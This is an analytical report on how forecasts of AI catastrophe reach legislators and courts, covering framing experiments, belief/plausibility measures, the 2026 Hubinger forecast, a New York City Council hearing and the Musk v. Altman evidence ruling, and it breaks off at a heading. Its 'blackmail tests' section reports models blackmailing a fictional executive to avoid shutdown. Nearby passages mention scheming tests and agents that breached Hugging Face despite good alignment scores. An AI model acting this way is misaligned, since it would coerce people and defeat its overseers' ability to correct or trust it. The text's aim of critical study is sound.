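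A vote on a law to prevent a disaster implies a judgment about the disaster's probability, even if nobody states one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a law would cost $50 billion and halve the chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The law pays for itself if the chance of the disaster is above 1%, because half of 1% of $10 trillion is $50 billion. A legislator who accepts those figures and votes no on grounds of cost is treating the risk as below 1%. The legislator only needs to judge whether the risk is above or below that threshold, so estimates of 3% and 12% lead to the same vote.

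People can challenge a stated number before anyone knows the outcome. A sceptic might put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1 in a million, but say that an AI-run cyberattack that shut down the power grid would raise their estimate to 1 in 1,000. If they also give such an attack a 1% chance of happening, the risk from that route alone is 1% of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 100,000, which is ten times their original total. The sceptic then has to change at least one of the three numbers. Nobody could have found this contradiction if the sceptic had said only "very unlikely".

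Scoring forecasts of an unprecedented catastrophe is harder. In *War and Chance*, Friedman uses a database of nearly a million geopolitical forecasts to argue that analysts can form meaningful probabilities about foreign policy. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for geopolitics, where there are many roughly similar past events, but deny that it applies to extinction.

One partial answer is to forecast smaller disasters. Harford describes a project involving Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for his research on forecasting, in which AI forecasters estimate the chance that AI will cause the loss of at least a thousand lives or a billion pounds. People will be able to check some of these forecasts against what happens. Smaller disasters could then help people estimate the risk of larger ones, as small impacts do for asteroids, but only if small and large AI disasters have related causes. A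 thousand deaths from faulty medical software would reveal little about whether humans can keep control of a system cleverer than themselves.

### Numbers and words before national security officials

Critics of using numbers in intelligence work have long predicted that precise figures will look more scientific than they are and make leaders rash, and that analysts who think in words will make mistakes when forced to use numbers. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested both predictions in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, with 407 national security officials, most of them US military officers, and 3,017 people recruited online.

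In the first experiment, participants read about proposed operations, such as a raid to free hostages in Syria. Some read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the site, and others read that the chance was 65%. In this scenario, both groups also read that the analysts' judgments were subjective and based on incomplete information. Participants then used seven-point scales to rate their support for acting and their support for waiting until they knew more.

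The numbers made some participants more cautious and did not make the others rash. Among 199 officials who read one version of the hostage scenario, average support for the raid was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, while support for waiting was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers. Online participants were also more cautious with numbers. The other 208 officials, who read three scenarios, showed no significant change in their overall support for acting.

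Participants who saw numbers may have been more cautious because the numbers described a riskier raid than the words did. The researchers converted each word to the midpoint of its range on a scale of seven equal steps, so a raid "unlikely" to harm civilians became one with a 35% chance of harming them. In an earlier survey that they cite, people typically took "unlikely" to mean about 16%. The stated odds of success were also lower, at 65% for "likely" and 80% for "very likely", which people tend to understand as 69% and 85%. The experiment is good evidence that officials don't treat words and numbers as interchangeable, but weaker evidence that numbers in themselves make people careful.

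The second experiment showed a drawback. The 208 officials and 1,561 online participants each answered 35 questions, such as how likely it was that Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Some answered in percentages and others chose from the seven phrases. The researchers scored answers by their squared error, so lower scores are better. Giving a false statement a 90% probability scores 0.81, and giving it 60% scores 0.36.

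Officials who used percentages scored 14% worse than those who used phrases, and online participants 11% worse. With a different assumption about what the phrases meant, the gaps shrank to 6% and 4%. Excessive certainty explained the difference. Officials' answers were on average 26 percentage points away from 50% when they used numbers, compared with 19 points when they used phrases. The difference was not significant among the better-scoring half of participants, so the problem lay mostly with the lower-scoring half. It may also be easy to reduce. Friedman (2025), *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, a later study of 1,894 officials, found that two minutes of training significantly improved performance.

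Applying this to AI takes some care because the key probabilities in the scenarios were mostly between 35% and 80%, far from the 0.1% or 5% of many AI forecasts. "Caution" is also ambiguous when the proposal is an AI law, since a cautious legislator might delay either the law or the technology. The result about estimators carries over best. An AI expert who has to give a percentage may state a more extreme view than they would in words.

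### Belief and plausibility

A third proposal is to give two numbers instead of one. Lohn (2026) makes it in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), arguing that a single probability mixes randomness with ignorance, and that ignorance is the larger part of AI risk.

Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die. One has a star and two are blank. What is the chance of rolling a star?

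- You know of one star among six sides, so the evidence supports a star to the extent of 1/6. Lohn calls this belief.
- You know that two sides are blank, so at most four could have stars. This gives 4/6, the plausibility of a star.
- One of the three sides you have seen has a star, so if you had to give a single probability, 1/3 would be reasonable.

Belief and plausibility differ by 3/6 because you haven't seen three of the die's six sides. If you looked at those sides, they would both equal the true probability.

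For an expert's opinion, Lohn divides 100% into evidence for the catastrophe, evidence against it, and ignorance. Belief is the evidence for. Plausibility is whatever remains after subtracting the evidence against. The probability is the evidence for, divided by the evidence for and against together. Very different states of knowledge can then produce the same probability:

| | Belief (evidence for) | Evidence against | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
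|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The die | 17% | 33% | 50% | 67% | 33% |
| An expert who knows a lot | 25% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| An expert who knows little | 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.6% | 99.7% | 25% |

A legislator who hears "25%" from both experts can't tell which one is well informed. The well-informed expert's figure is unlikely to change, so the legislature might as well decide now. The other expert's figure could rise or fall sharply after the next good study, which is a reason to fund that study and to prefer laws that are easy to reverse.

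Lohn wants legislators to keep asking for the probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The answers could show where a disagreement lies. Lohn shows that a sceptic who puts the probability at 0.1% and a worried expert who puts it at 25% could in theory give the evidence for catastrophe the same weight, 0.05%, and differ only over the evidence against it and how much they don't know.

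The method becomes less attractive when an analyst has to combine experts. Suppose two experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. The result depends on what the analyst does with the remaining 85% and 80%, and on which of two standard formulas, Dempster's rule or Yager's rule, the analyst picks:

| Treatment of the remainder | Combined belief | Combined plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| All ignorance, either rule | 32% | 100% |
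| All evidence against, Dempster's rule | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| All evidence against, Yager's rule | 3% | 32% |

The 4.2% is lower than either expert's figure because the calculation treats complete ignorance as even odds, so an expert's estimate of 15% counts as evidence against catastrophe. A legislator who started at 1% would take the same estimate as a warning. Lohn admits that the rules can give varied and even paradoxical results, and that experts may be worse at estimating belief and plausibility because they have had less practice.

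Lohn's main argument for the pairs is that they communicate risk better, but the brief cites no experiment on how people read them. Readers might misread "plausible", which ordinarily suggests that something is fairly likely. Readers of climate reports kept to their own sense of "very unlikely" even when they could look up the official definition. Readers might also treat the pair as a range and pick the end they prefer, as people did with other ambiguous ranges. Lohn expects some plausibility figures to be alarmingly large and thinks they might motivate more aggressive policy.

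The die would make a good test because questions about it have right answers. Researchers could describe it to legislative staff using a probability, a pair or plain words, and then ask how many stars it could have and whether it would be worth paying to see another side.

### How each approach could mislead

Take a witness who thinks an AI catastrophe by 2050 is about 5% likely, on thin evidence. In Lohn's terms, that could be 1% evidence for, 19% against and 80% ignorance. The witness could testify in any of these ways:

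| What the witness says | What a listener may wrongly conclude |
|---|---|
| "Nobody can put a reliable number on this" | The risk is negligible, or is whatever the listener already thought |
| "About 5%" | Somebody measured or calculated it |
| "Belief is 1% and plausibility is 81%" | The catastrophe is 81% likely, or 41%, halfway between the two |

No experiment has compared these three statements, so the right-hand column is inferred from studies of words, numbers and ranges. The errors differ in how easily a witness can correct them. The witness can address the second by adding one sentence: "This is my judgment, and there are no past cases to check it against." The hostage scenario carried a similar warning, and the officials who saw percentages in it were no more ready to act. To correct the third, the witness has to teach the committee two technical definitions. The first is the hardest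 to correct, because listeners silently fill in their own numbers and the witness never learns what they were.

On present evidence, a witness does better to give the probability, say that it is a judgment, and answer Lohn's two questions in ordinary language, without figures. This partly satisfies Narayanan and Kapoor, who say that forecasts should come with a clear explanation of the process and evidence behind them, but it doesn't answer their objection to laws that rest on the forecast alone. A legislature that restricts AI because of this testimony would have to defend the witness's reasons to the people the restrictions burden, and a figure such as 5% would not make weak reasons stronger.

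## AI forecasts and test results before legislators

Researchers have tested far fewer politicians than mock jurors, and the best-known studies of politicians' reasoning did not ask about AI risks. These studies suggest that politicians misread numbers in much the same ways as other people, and that their political commitments cause additional errors.

### How politicians read numbers

The Royal Statistical Society has twice asked British members of parliament (MPs) for the chance of getting two heads in two coin tosses, which is 25%. In the first survey, published in 2012, about 40% of 97 MPs answered correctly, although roughly three-quarters said they felt confident with numbers. In the second, ten years later, 52% of 101 MPs answered correctly.

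The second survey also included a question similar to interpreting an AI safety test. MPs were asked how likely you are to have a virus if you test positive and the test wrongly gives a positive result to 1 in 1,000 people who don't have it. The answer depends on how common the virus is, which the question didn't state, but only 16% of the MPs said there was not enough information. If the test never misses an infection, the answer is 91% when 1 person in 100 has the virus, 50% when 1 in 1,000 does and 9% when 1 in 10,000 does. These were quick survey questions, so an MP with a briefing note and more time might do better.

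Politicians also respond to how a choice is framed. *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2018) compared incumbent politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel with ordinary citizens on decision tasks. The politicians were at least as prone to common errors. They were more inclined to keep spending on a failing project because of what they had already spent, and to stick with whichever policy the researchers labelled the status quo. Their willingness to take risks also depended strongly on whether the options were described as gains or losses.

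By analogy, a legislator may vote differently after hearing "a 10% chance of extinction" than after hearing "a 90% chance that humanity survives." A witness can give both figures. The status quo effect is harder to guard against, because almost every AI bill would change current law.

Prior opinions can distort even simple arithmetic. *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues, 2019) reports survey experiments in which 954 Danish politicians compared the performance of two service providers, such as two schools. Each comparison had a correct answer. When the providers had neutral labels, politicians' views on privatisation could not influence their reading. When one was labelled public and the other private, politicians often misread figures that conflicted with their views. Giving them more evidence increased the influence of their prior attitudes, contrary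 to the researchers' expectations.

A committee comparing mandatory and voluntary AI testing could face the same problem. In an invented example, 15 of 1,500 systems under the mandatory scheme later cause a serious incident, compared with 8 of 400 under the voluntary one. The mandatory scheme has the lower rate, 1% compared with 2%, but an opponent of regulation might notice only that 15 is more than 8. Committee staff could first show the table with the schemes labelled A and B, ask members which did better, and then reveal the names. Nobody has tested this as a remedy, but it copies the condition in which the Danish politicians could not tell which option their attitudes favoured.

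In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville studied officials and practitioners at workshops run with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Participants estimated the effect of a development programme, saw results from a study and estimated again. They revised their estimates more after good news than after bad news, and paid too little attention to the width of the confidence interval.

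The second error, ignoring a study's margin of error, could be large for AI test results. Suppose a legislator thinks a monitor catches 50% of an AI agent's attempts at sabotage, give or take 20 percentage points, and a new study reports 80%. If the study's margin of error is 5 points, the legislator should move to about 78%. If it is 30 points, they should move only to about 59%. (The calculation weights each figure by one over the square of its margin.) Someone who ignores the margin would reach the same estimate in both cases. The finding may not carry over to legislators judging AI risk, though, because most of the participants were not elected and an estimate of a programme's benefits is very different from a forecast of catastrophe.

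### How legislators differ from jurors

Staff could correct some of these errors, but many legislators have few staff. García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes meetings with UK parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025 on behalf of ControlAI, which campaigns for AI regulation. MPs typically had three to five staff, many of whom worked mainly on constituents' problems. Members of the House of Lords often had fewer, and some had none. García Martínez estimates that 80% to 85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks.

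Courts try to exclude jurors who have made up their minds, whereas politicians win elections by announcing their views. Parties also expect loyalty, so a member who privately finds a risk estimate convincing may still vote with colleagues who don't. Jurors hear evidence that a judge has screened, with both sides present, but legislators can meet a lobbyist and a campaigner separately, and neither has to answer the other.

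Legislators also have no duty to decide. A jury must try to reach a verdict even on weak evidence, but a committee can let a bill lapse without recording why. If members underestimate a risk, the only visible result may be that nothing happens. This makes distorted judgments harder to study in a legislature than in a mock trial, where researchers can compare verdicts.

### One sentence about extinction

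Evan Hubinger of Anthropic estimated a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade, and in September 2026 his forecast reached legislators in several versions. He was replying to Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic and had written that people building AI believed it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". According to FOX LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, Hubinger then clarified that the risk from present models was low and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.

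The forecast has a number, an event and a period, which is more than most public forecasts contain. Even so, journalists changed each part of it:

- The headline of Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, dropped "more than", which turned a minimum into an estimate.
- Maxwell's opening sentence added the condition "without proper safeguards". If Hubinger had meant that, and thought there was an even chance of safeguards that removed the risk, the overall forecast would have been only above 5%.
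- Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported a "non-zero chance", a phrase that also fits one in a billion.
- Red Hot Cyber quoted Hubinger as thinking that "the percentage will exceed 10% within the next decade". In this version, the decade is when the estimate will rise, so the present risk could be far lower.

Coxon's "end of the decade" may also explain why one critic wrongly gave Hubinger's deadline as 2030. The two phrases sound alike and appeared in neighbouring posts, but the deadlines they refer to are about six years apart.

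As GDN Online noted, Hubinger did not explain how AI would kill everyone. Legislators could therefore picture different events before they consider the probability. One who thinks of today's chatbots could easily find a 10% probability absurd, while one who thinks of a machine far cleverer than any human might not.

Politicians responded within days. Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, said Washington needed to "wake up". Among Republicans, Senator Ted Cruz pointed to legislation on catastrophic AI risks, and Representative Anna Paulina Luna asked for a special session of the House. President Trump said he had no concerns about AI leading to human extinction. *Former Anthropic researcher behind 'AI could kill us' warning* (Koopman, 2026) reports that by September 16 the UK parliament had invited Coxon to give evidence.

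The 10% figure may not explain the politicians' reaction. The warnings came after AI agents had hacked outside systems and several safety researchers had resigned, and no politician mentions 10% in the remarks Reuters quotes. They may have reacted to who was speaking or to the phrase "kill all humans", and might have reacted the same way to an estimate of 2%.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) suggests another reason for the alarm. People inside an AI company can use 10% as shorthand for being very uncertain about a new technology, while people outside compare it with the risks they accept from planes, drugs and nuclear reactors, for which 10% would be intolerable. Both groups may understand the percentage correctly and still disagree about whether it is an expression of uncertainty or a risk estimate like those for planes and drugs. A legislator can find out which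 the forecaster means by asking what evidence would move the figure to 1% or 50%.

The choice of speakers can matter as much as what they say. Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators on September 16, with an hour for the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the campaigner Max Tegmark and the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, noted that nobody from the main AI companies was due to speak. The earlier experiments on weak evidence suggest that listeners who notice a one-sided list of speakers may discount what they hear, while those who don't may mistake three people's views for those of the whole field.

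### The New York City Council hearing

On October 5, all 51 members of the New York City Council could question three former AI researchers and staff from four AI companies. The council was considering ten bills. One proposal would require third parties to approve AI systems used in the city (Izaguirre, 2026, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*).

Coxon told the council that, on the current path, it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control to these AIs", and that this could end in extinction. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, described a possible AI takeover in which a group of superintelligent systems waits to act until nobody can shut it down, according to 高's report for a Chinese financial news site, *AI风险吹哨人”作证*. Gioino (2026), in *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*, reports that Turner puts the chance of a takeover at "roughly one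 in three", but does not quote Turner giving the council that figure.

In the Guardian on September 14, Turner had put the chance of an AI takeover at one in three. EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* says the passage gave no time horizon. At a summit on October 23, Turner gave one in three as the chance that AI kills humanity within ten years. The later forecast is considerably more pessimistic, because a takeover need not kill anyone and the earlier estimate was not limited to ten years. Someone who remembered only "one in three" would not notice the difference. Turner may have changed their mind or been speaking loosely.

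Other figures were also in circulation. Axios reported estimates from Hinton, Elon Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarised an essay by Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, who gave a figure of about 50% without claiming precision. As reported, the forecasts were:

| Who | Figure | Event | Period | Condition | Basis |
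|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Next decade | Missing | Personal judgment |
| Coxon | Over 50% ("more likely than not") | Humanity loses control of AI | Missing | "On the current path" | Judgment, with reasons |
| Turner, September | About 1 in 3 | AI takeover | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Turner, October | 1 in 3 | AI kills humanity | Ten years | Missing | Intuition from experience |
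| Irving | About 50% | Superintelligent AI kills all humans | Missing | Unclear | Judgment |
| Hinton | 10% to 20% | Human extinction | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Musk | Up to 20% | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Missing | Missing | Missing |

Only Hubinger's forecast and Turner's October forecast describe nearly the same event over the same period, and they are consistent because one in three is more than 10%. It is unclear whether Irving's figure is conditional on someone building superintelligent AI or includes the chance that nobody does.

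Hubinger and Coxon could agree completely, because the same person can give different probabilities for loss of control and for extinction. Someone who puts loss of control at 55%, and thinks extinction would follow in a fifth of those cases, puts extinction at 11%. A reporter who averaged 10%, 33% and 50% would get 31%, which isn't the probability of any outcome the speakers described.

One forecaster can give several of these numbers. In a 2023 post that Longterm Wiki reproduces, Paul Christiano distinguishes between extinction, a bad future and an AI takeover. He gave a 22% chance of a takeover and an 11% chance that most humans would die because of one. He put the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%. A campaigner could quote the 46% and an opponent could quote the 11%, each as Christiano's estimate of the risk from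 AI.

### The companies' answer

Julie Menin, the council's speaker, asked each of the four companies to "quantify the risk posed by AI in the worst case catastrophic scenario". Stan (2026) reports in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* that none could. Hubinger had posted a personal estimate a month earlier, but it did not commit Anthropic to a figure.

Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said "I don't know", then added that it didn't matter whether the chance was "1% or 10% or 20%", because none of these was acceptable. Menin called the answer "flippant at best".

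Dwyer's argument is sound if all three figures exceed the highest acceptable risk. But the council also had to decide how much cost to impose on companies and residents, and a bill that is worth its cost if the risk is 20% may not be if the risk is 1%. Dwyer added that OpenAI should not train models without an "extremely strong case" that humans can control them, but that phrase doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. A 1 in 100 chance of losing control might seem extremely small to a software company but far too high to an aircraft regulator.

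Naming the three percentages also risks misleading council members. They had asked for a number and might remember 1% to 20% as OpenAI's estimate, although Dwyer had offered the figures only as examples.

Menin's question was ambiguous too. It could mean "How likely is the worst case?" or "How bad would it be?", and a witness could truthfully answer either. The council would have learned more by asking whether the company had ever internally estimated the probability of a specific event by a specific date.

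Another former OpenAI researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave evidence that bore more directly on the bill for outside approval. Gioino reports that Kokotajlo discussed the OpenAI agents that, during an internal test, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Kokotajlo said these agents had "reasonable-looking scores on their alignment evaluations". This case shows that an unsafe system can get a good score, but one case can't show how often that happens, which a council relying on outside tests would need to know.

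Jumaane Williams, New York City's elected public advocate, asked the companies which guardrail they would resist most, and why (NYC Public Advocate, 2026). If the companies answer according to their interests, they might reveal which rule would hurt them most, though that is not necessarily the rule that protects people best.

### "Half of AI researchers"

Another well-known figure comes from a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. The project invited about 4,300 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 responded. One question was about the probability that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 10%.

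Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin used the result in a March 2023 *New York Times* essay that called on world leaders to act. They compared the risk to boarding a plane when half its engineers say there is a 10% chance of a crash. In 2026, Axios used a similar comparison for Hubinger's forecast. In a talk in March 2023, Harris and Raskin gave the shorter version of the claim that became famous, which is that half of AI researchers believe there is at least a 10% chance that humans go extinct from our inability to control AI.

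| | Survey | Quoted version |
|---|---|---|
| People | 162 respondents who received this question | "Over 700" in the essay, "AI researchers" in the talk |
| Event | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment | Both in the essay, extinction alone in the talk |
| Period | None | None |
| Other wording | A broader question had a median of 5% | Left out |

A random sample of 162 would be accurate to within about 8 percentage points, so nonresponse matters more than the difference between 162 and 738. Only about 17% of those invited took part, and worried researchers may have been more or less willing to answer than others. A reported share of one-half could reflect a true share of one-third if worried researchers were twice as willing to answer, or two-thirds if they were half as willing.

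The choice of question also matters. The broader question covered extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances of any kind, while a narrower one covered only cases caused by losing control of AI. The narrower outcome can't be more probable, yet its median estimate was twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, and chance may explain some of the gap. Naming a specific cause may also have made the catastrophe easier to imagine.

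The much larger 2023 survey, the source of the 5% median cited earlier, found the same pattern, with a median of 10% for the narrower question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The claim of "about half" is therefore at the top of that range. An opponent of regulation could cite the same survey to say that at least half of researchers put the risk at 5% or less. A legislator who hears both claims may conclude that somebody is lying, although the two sides are citing answers to different questions.

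### The blackmail tests

Laboratory results can lose their context just as easily. In 2025, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of 16 AI models that Hubinger co-wrote. Its best-known test worked roughly like this:

1. The model ran the email account of an invented company.
2. It read messages showing that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon.
3. It also read messages showing that the executive was having an affair.
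4. The researchers recorded whether it threatened to reveal the affair.

In a 2025 Anthropic study, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid being replaced in 96% of runs, and three other leading models did so in about 80%. The researchers had deliberately closed off most other ways for a model to avoid replacement, and they said they knew of no such behaviour in real use.

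A politician with 20 seconds to speak might say, "AI models blackmail people to avoid being shut down." That is true of the test, but listeners may think it describes ordinary AI use. If they also hear "96%", they may take it as the chance that an office assistant will threaten its users.

The rate of blackmail in real use depends on how often the circumstances of the test occur. If one in 10 million deployments put a model in those circumstances, a 96% rate in the test would imply about one case of blackmail per 10.4 million deployments, plus any that arise in other ways. Nobody has a good estimate of how often those circumstances occur, and they may become more common as companies give AI agents more access to private information.

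The test is strong evidence against a claim that the model would never blackmail someone. An opponent might dismiss the result because the researchers arranged the scene so carefully, but engineers also test brakes in conditions that drivers rarely meet, and a car that fails is still defective. The test can't measure how often a model will blackmail someone.

The artificial setting could have made the headline rate too low as well as too high. When researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs in which it concluded that it was being tested. The researchers did not assign these conclusions at random, so something else may have caused the difference.

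A fair summary for a legislature would read, "One model chose blackmail in 96% of runs of an invented scenario that left it few other ways to avoid being replaced. This shows that the model was capable of blackmail and sometimes inclined to it, but not how often it would happen in real use."

Campaigners have used similar tests in briefings. García Martínez recommends a December 2024 study by Apollo Research on whether AI models scheme against their developers, along with a two-minute video and a newspaper article about it. A video that short has little room to explain the models' instructions, which matter because in some tests researchers told the model to pursue its goal at all costs. Williams cited a personal exchange with Claude about how far an AI might go to preserve itself. Such a conversation shows what a model writes when asked about self-preservation, which is much weaker evidence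 than a repeated test of what it does.

### Advice from campaigners

García Martínez and colleagues briefed more than 70 parliamentarians, and one in three agreed to support ControlAI's campaign publicly. That is an impressive result for a statement about extinction, but it doesn't measure the effect of the briefings, because the parliamentarians had all agreed to a meeting and there was no comparison group that received a different briefing or none.

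García Martínez's talking points include no probability of catastrophe. The main recommendation is to begin with a 2023 statement by scientists and company leaders that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and then to show the list of signatories. Busy people have good reason to rely on authorities, but the statement contains no figure, date or scenario, so someone who puts the risk at 1% could sign it as readily as someone who puts it at 50%. The list also leaves out experts who would have refused to sign.

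Another recommended argument compares AI with bridges, drugs and aircraft, whose makers must show that they are safe. García Martínez argues that AI is comparable to these high-risk industries, which have strict safety standards, and so should have such standards too. Setting out the premises informs legislators because they can see which ones someone who disagrees would have to reject. Polls and newspaper articles don't inform them in this way. ControlAI found that 87% of people in the UK would require developers to prove that their systems are safe. An MP may learn from this how voters feel about AI, but not how dangerous it is.

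The advice on memory is useful whatever the message. García Martínez warns against dense detail because parliamentarians have to explain their position to colleagues and constituents, so they need points they can repeat in their own words. But conditions, time spans and margins of error are details, and the easiest to lose. One suggested talking point, which is easy to remember, quotes Amodei as saying that "maybe" we understand 3% of how AI systems work, though nobody has defined what 100% would be.

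### Persuading and informing

Experiments on how to present AI risk have mostly measured interest or concern. In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) emailed more than 7,300 US state legislators about AI policy. Stories engaged the legislators about as well as expert information did. This result partly supports the campaigners' preference for memorable examples, and it is unusually relevant because the legislators didn't know they were in an experiment. But opening a link shows only attention, and an attentive legislator can still misread a claim.

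Emphasising one risk need not make people less concerned about others. At the New York hearing, a privacy group urged the council to deal with harms that AI is already causing (EPIC, 2026). Some critics fear that talk of extinction distracts from these harms. *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments on this question with 10,800 people in the US and UK. Reading about catastrophic risks made people more worried about them without making them less worried about present harms. Attention may be scarcer in a legislature than in a survey, though, because council members have limited time and must choose between bills.

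Counting signatures or votes can measure how well a briefing persuaded legislators, but not how well it informed them. Someone who wants to inform them should check whether their beliefs moved by the amount the evidence justifies, which may mean becoming less worried. For example, a briefing that reframes AI as a national security issue might win over a sceptical senator without teaching the senator anything about the probability of losing control of AI.

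Briefers could measure both support and understanding. A week after the meeting, they could ask each legislator whether they support the proposal. They could also ask what event the expert's figure described, over what period, under what conditions and on what evidence, and what the strongest reason is to doubt the figure. If supporters answer the questions about the figure no better than legislators who had no briefing, the campaign has won their votes without improving their understanding of the risk.

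## AI risk estimates in court

Anyone can quote a probability of AI catastrophe to a legislator, but in a US federal trial, a judge first has to decide whether the jury may hear it. In March 2026, the judge in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI barred Musk's expert witness from presenting other people's estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction.

### How a number reaches a jury

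A lawyer who wants an expert to give the jury a number has to overcome four possible objections under the Federal Rules of Evidence:

1. The number is irrelevant. Evidence must make some fact that matters to the case more or less probable. In Bayesian terms, its likelihood ratio must differ from 1.
2. It is unreliable. Rule 702, which now contains the Daubert test, requires a qualified expert, sufficient facts or data, and reliable methods that the expert has applied reliably to the case.
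3. It is hearsay, meaning a statement that someone made outside the courtroom and that a party now uses to prove that the statement is true. Nobody can cross-examine the person who made it. Experts may draw on such statements when they form their own opinions, but they can't just pass them on.
4. It is unfairly prejudicial. Rule 403 lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof.

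The side calling the expert has to show that the testimony more likely than not meets Rule 702. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to these rules, explains that a 2023 amendment spelled out this standard because many courts had treated the rule's requirements as affecting how much weight to give the testimony, instead of whether to admit it.

That 50% threshold applies to the soundness of the testimony, not the probability of the event the expert is predicting, though the two are easy to confuse. An expert may testify to a 1% risk if the judge finds it more likely than not that the estimate comes from reliable methods.

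### *Musk v. Altman*

Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit, gave it $38 million and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued the company and two other founders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, accusing them of abandoning its charitable mission for profit (Michigan Public, *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). They denied the accusation. Musk's lawyers chose Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook, to explain AI and its dangers.

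OpenAI asked the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, to exclude Russell's testimony. In its motion, OpenAI called him a "prominent AI doomer". The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court* points out that Altman and Russell had both signed the 2023 statement that reducing extinction risk should be a global priority. The inconsistency is awkward for OpenAI, but it doesn't settle whether the testimony should be excluded, because the statement contains no probability.

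At a hearing on March 13, OpenAI's lawyer said Russell had put the existential risk from human-level AI at 1% to 3% a year over ten years, according to Local News Matters. Those annual rates compound to about 10% to 26% over the decade. The lawyer argued that the figure had no scientific basis and might make jurors fear for themselves and their families. Musk's side replied that Russell had cited industry leaders' estimates only to support the view that such a risk existed.

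Russell had already discussed these estimates under oath in December 2025. In the passages quoted in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he could not say where other people's widely quoted estimates came from, except that they were best guesses. His main argument was that people would accept an extinction risk of something like 1 in 100 million a year, and that nothing the experts had said suggested the risk was anywhere near that low.

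A risk of 1% a year is a million times higher than 1 in 100 million, so the comparison would hold even if the experts had overestimated the risk a thousandfold. It would fail only if their guesses were almost no evidence of the true risk, which was roughly OpenAI's objection.

Gonzalez Rogers ruled on March 25, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026). Russell had offered four opinions:

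| Russell's opinion | Ruling |
|---|---|
| AI is a powerful and transformative technology | Admitted |
| Without more investment and progress in understanding and controlling AI, it presents substantial risks of misuse, systemic effects and malfunction | Admitted |
| Companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue human-level AI despite the risks | Admitted |
| If the risks are not adequately addressed, they could become catastrophic | Excluded |

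The judge found that Russell, who had studied AI for nearly 50 years, was qualified and that his first two opinions were directly related to Musk's theory of the case. OpenAI said the third opinion rested only on Russell's word and an anonymous news article. The judge accepted that opinion because Russell had long experience in the field and had cited evidence of massive private investment.

The judge rejected the fourth opinion because of the extinction probabilities Russell cited to support it. Musk's side confirmed that Russell did not adopt them as a personal opinion, and an expert cannot be a mere "conduit" for hearsay. The judge added that, to the extent the opinion relied on unsupported probabilities, the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighed its value as evidence. The ruling doesn't mention the 1% to 3% that OpenAI's lawyer attributed to Russell, so it is unclear whether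 that was ever Russell's own estimate.

Gonzalez Rogers ruled similarly when Musk's lawyers wanted to use deposition testimony in which former OpenAI board members discussed two news articles. The judge excluded the passages about a *Wall Street Journal* article because none of the witnesses had written it, but allowed questions about an *Economist* article that two of the board members had written. Likewise, lawyers can question AI risk forecasters about their own estimates, but Russell could not explain how other people had arrived at theirs.

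### The argument on April 30

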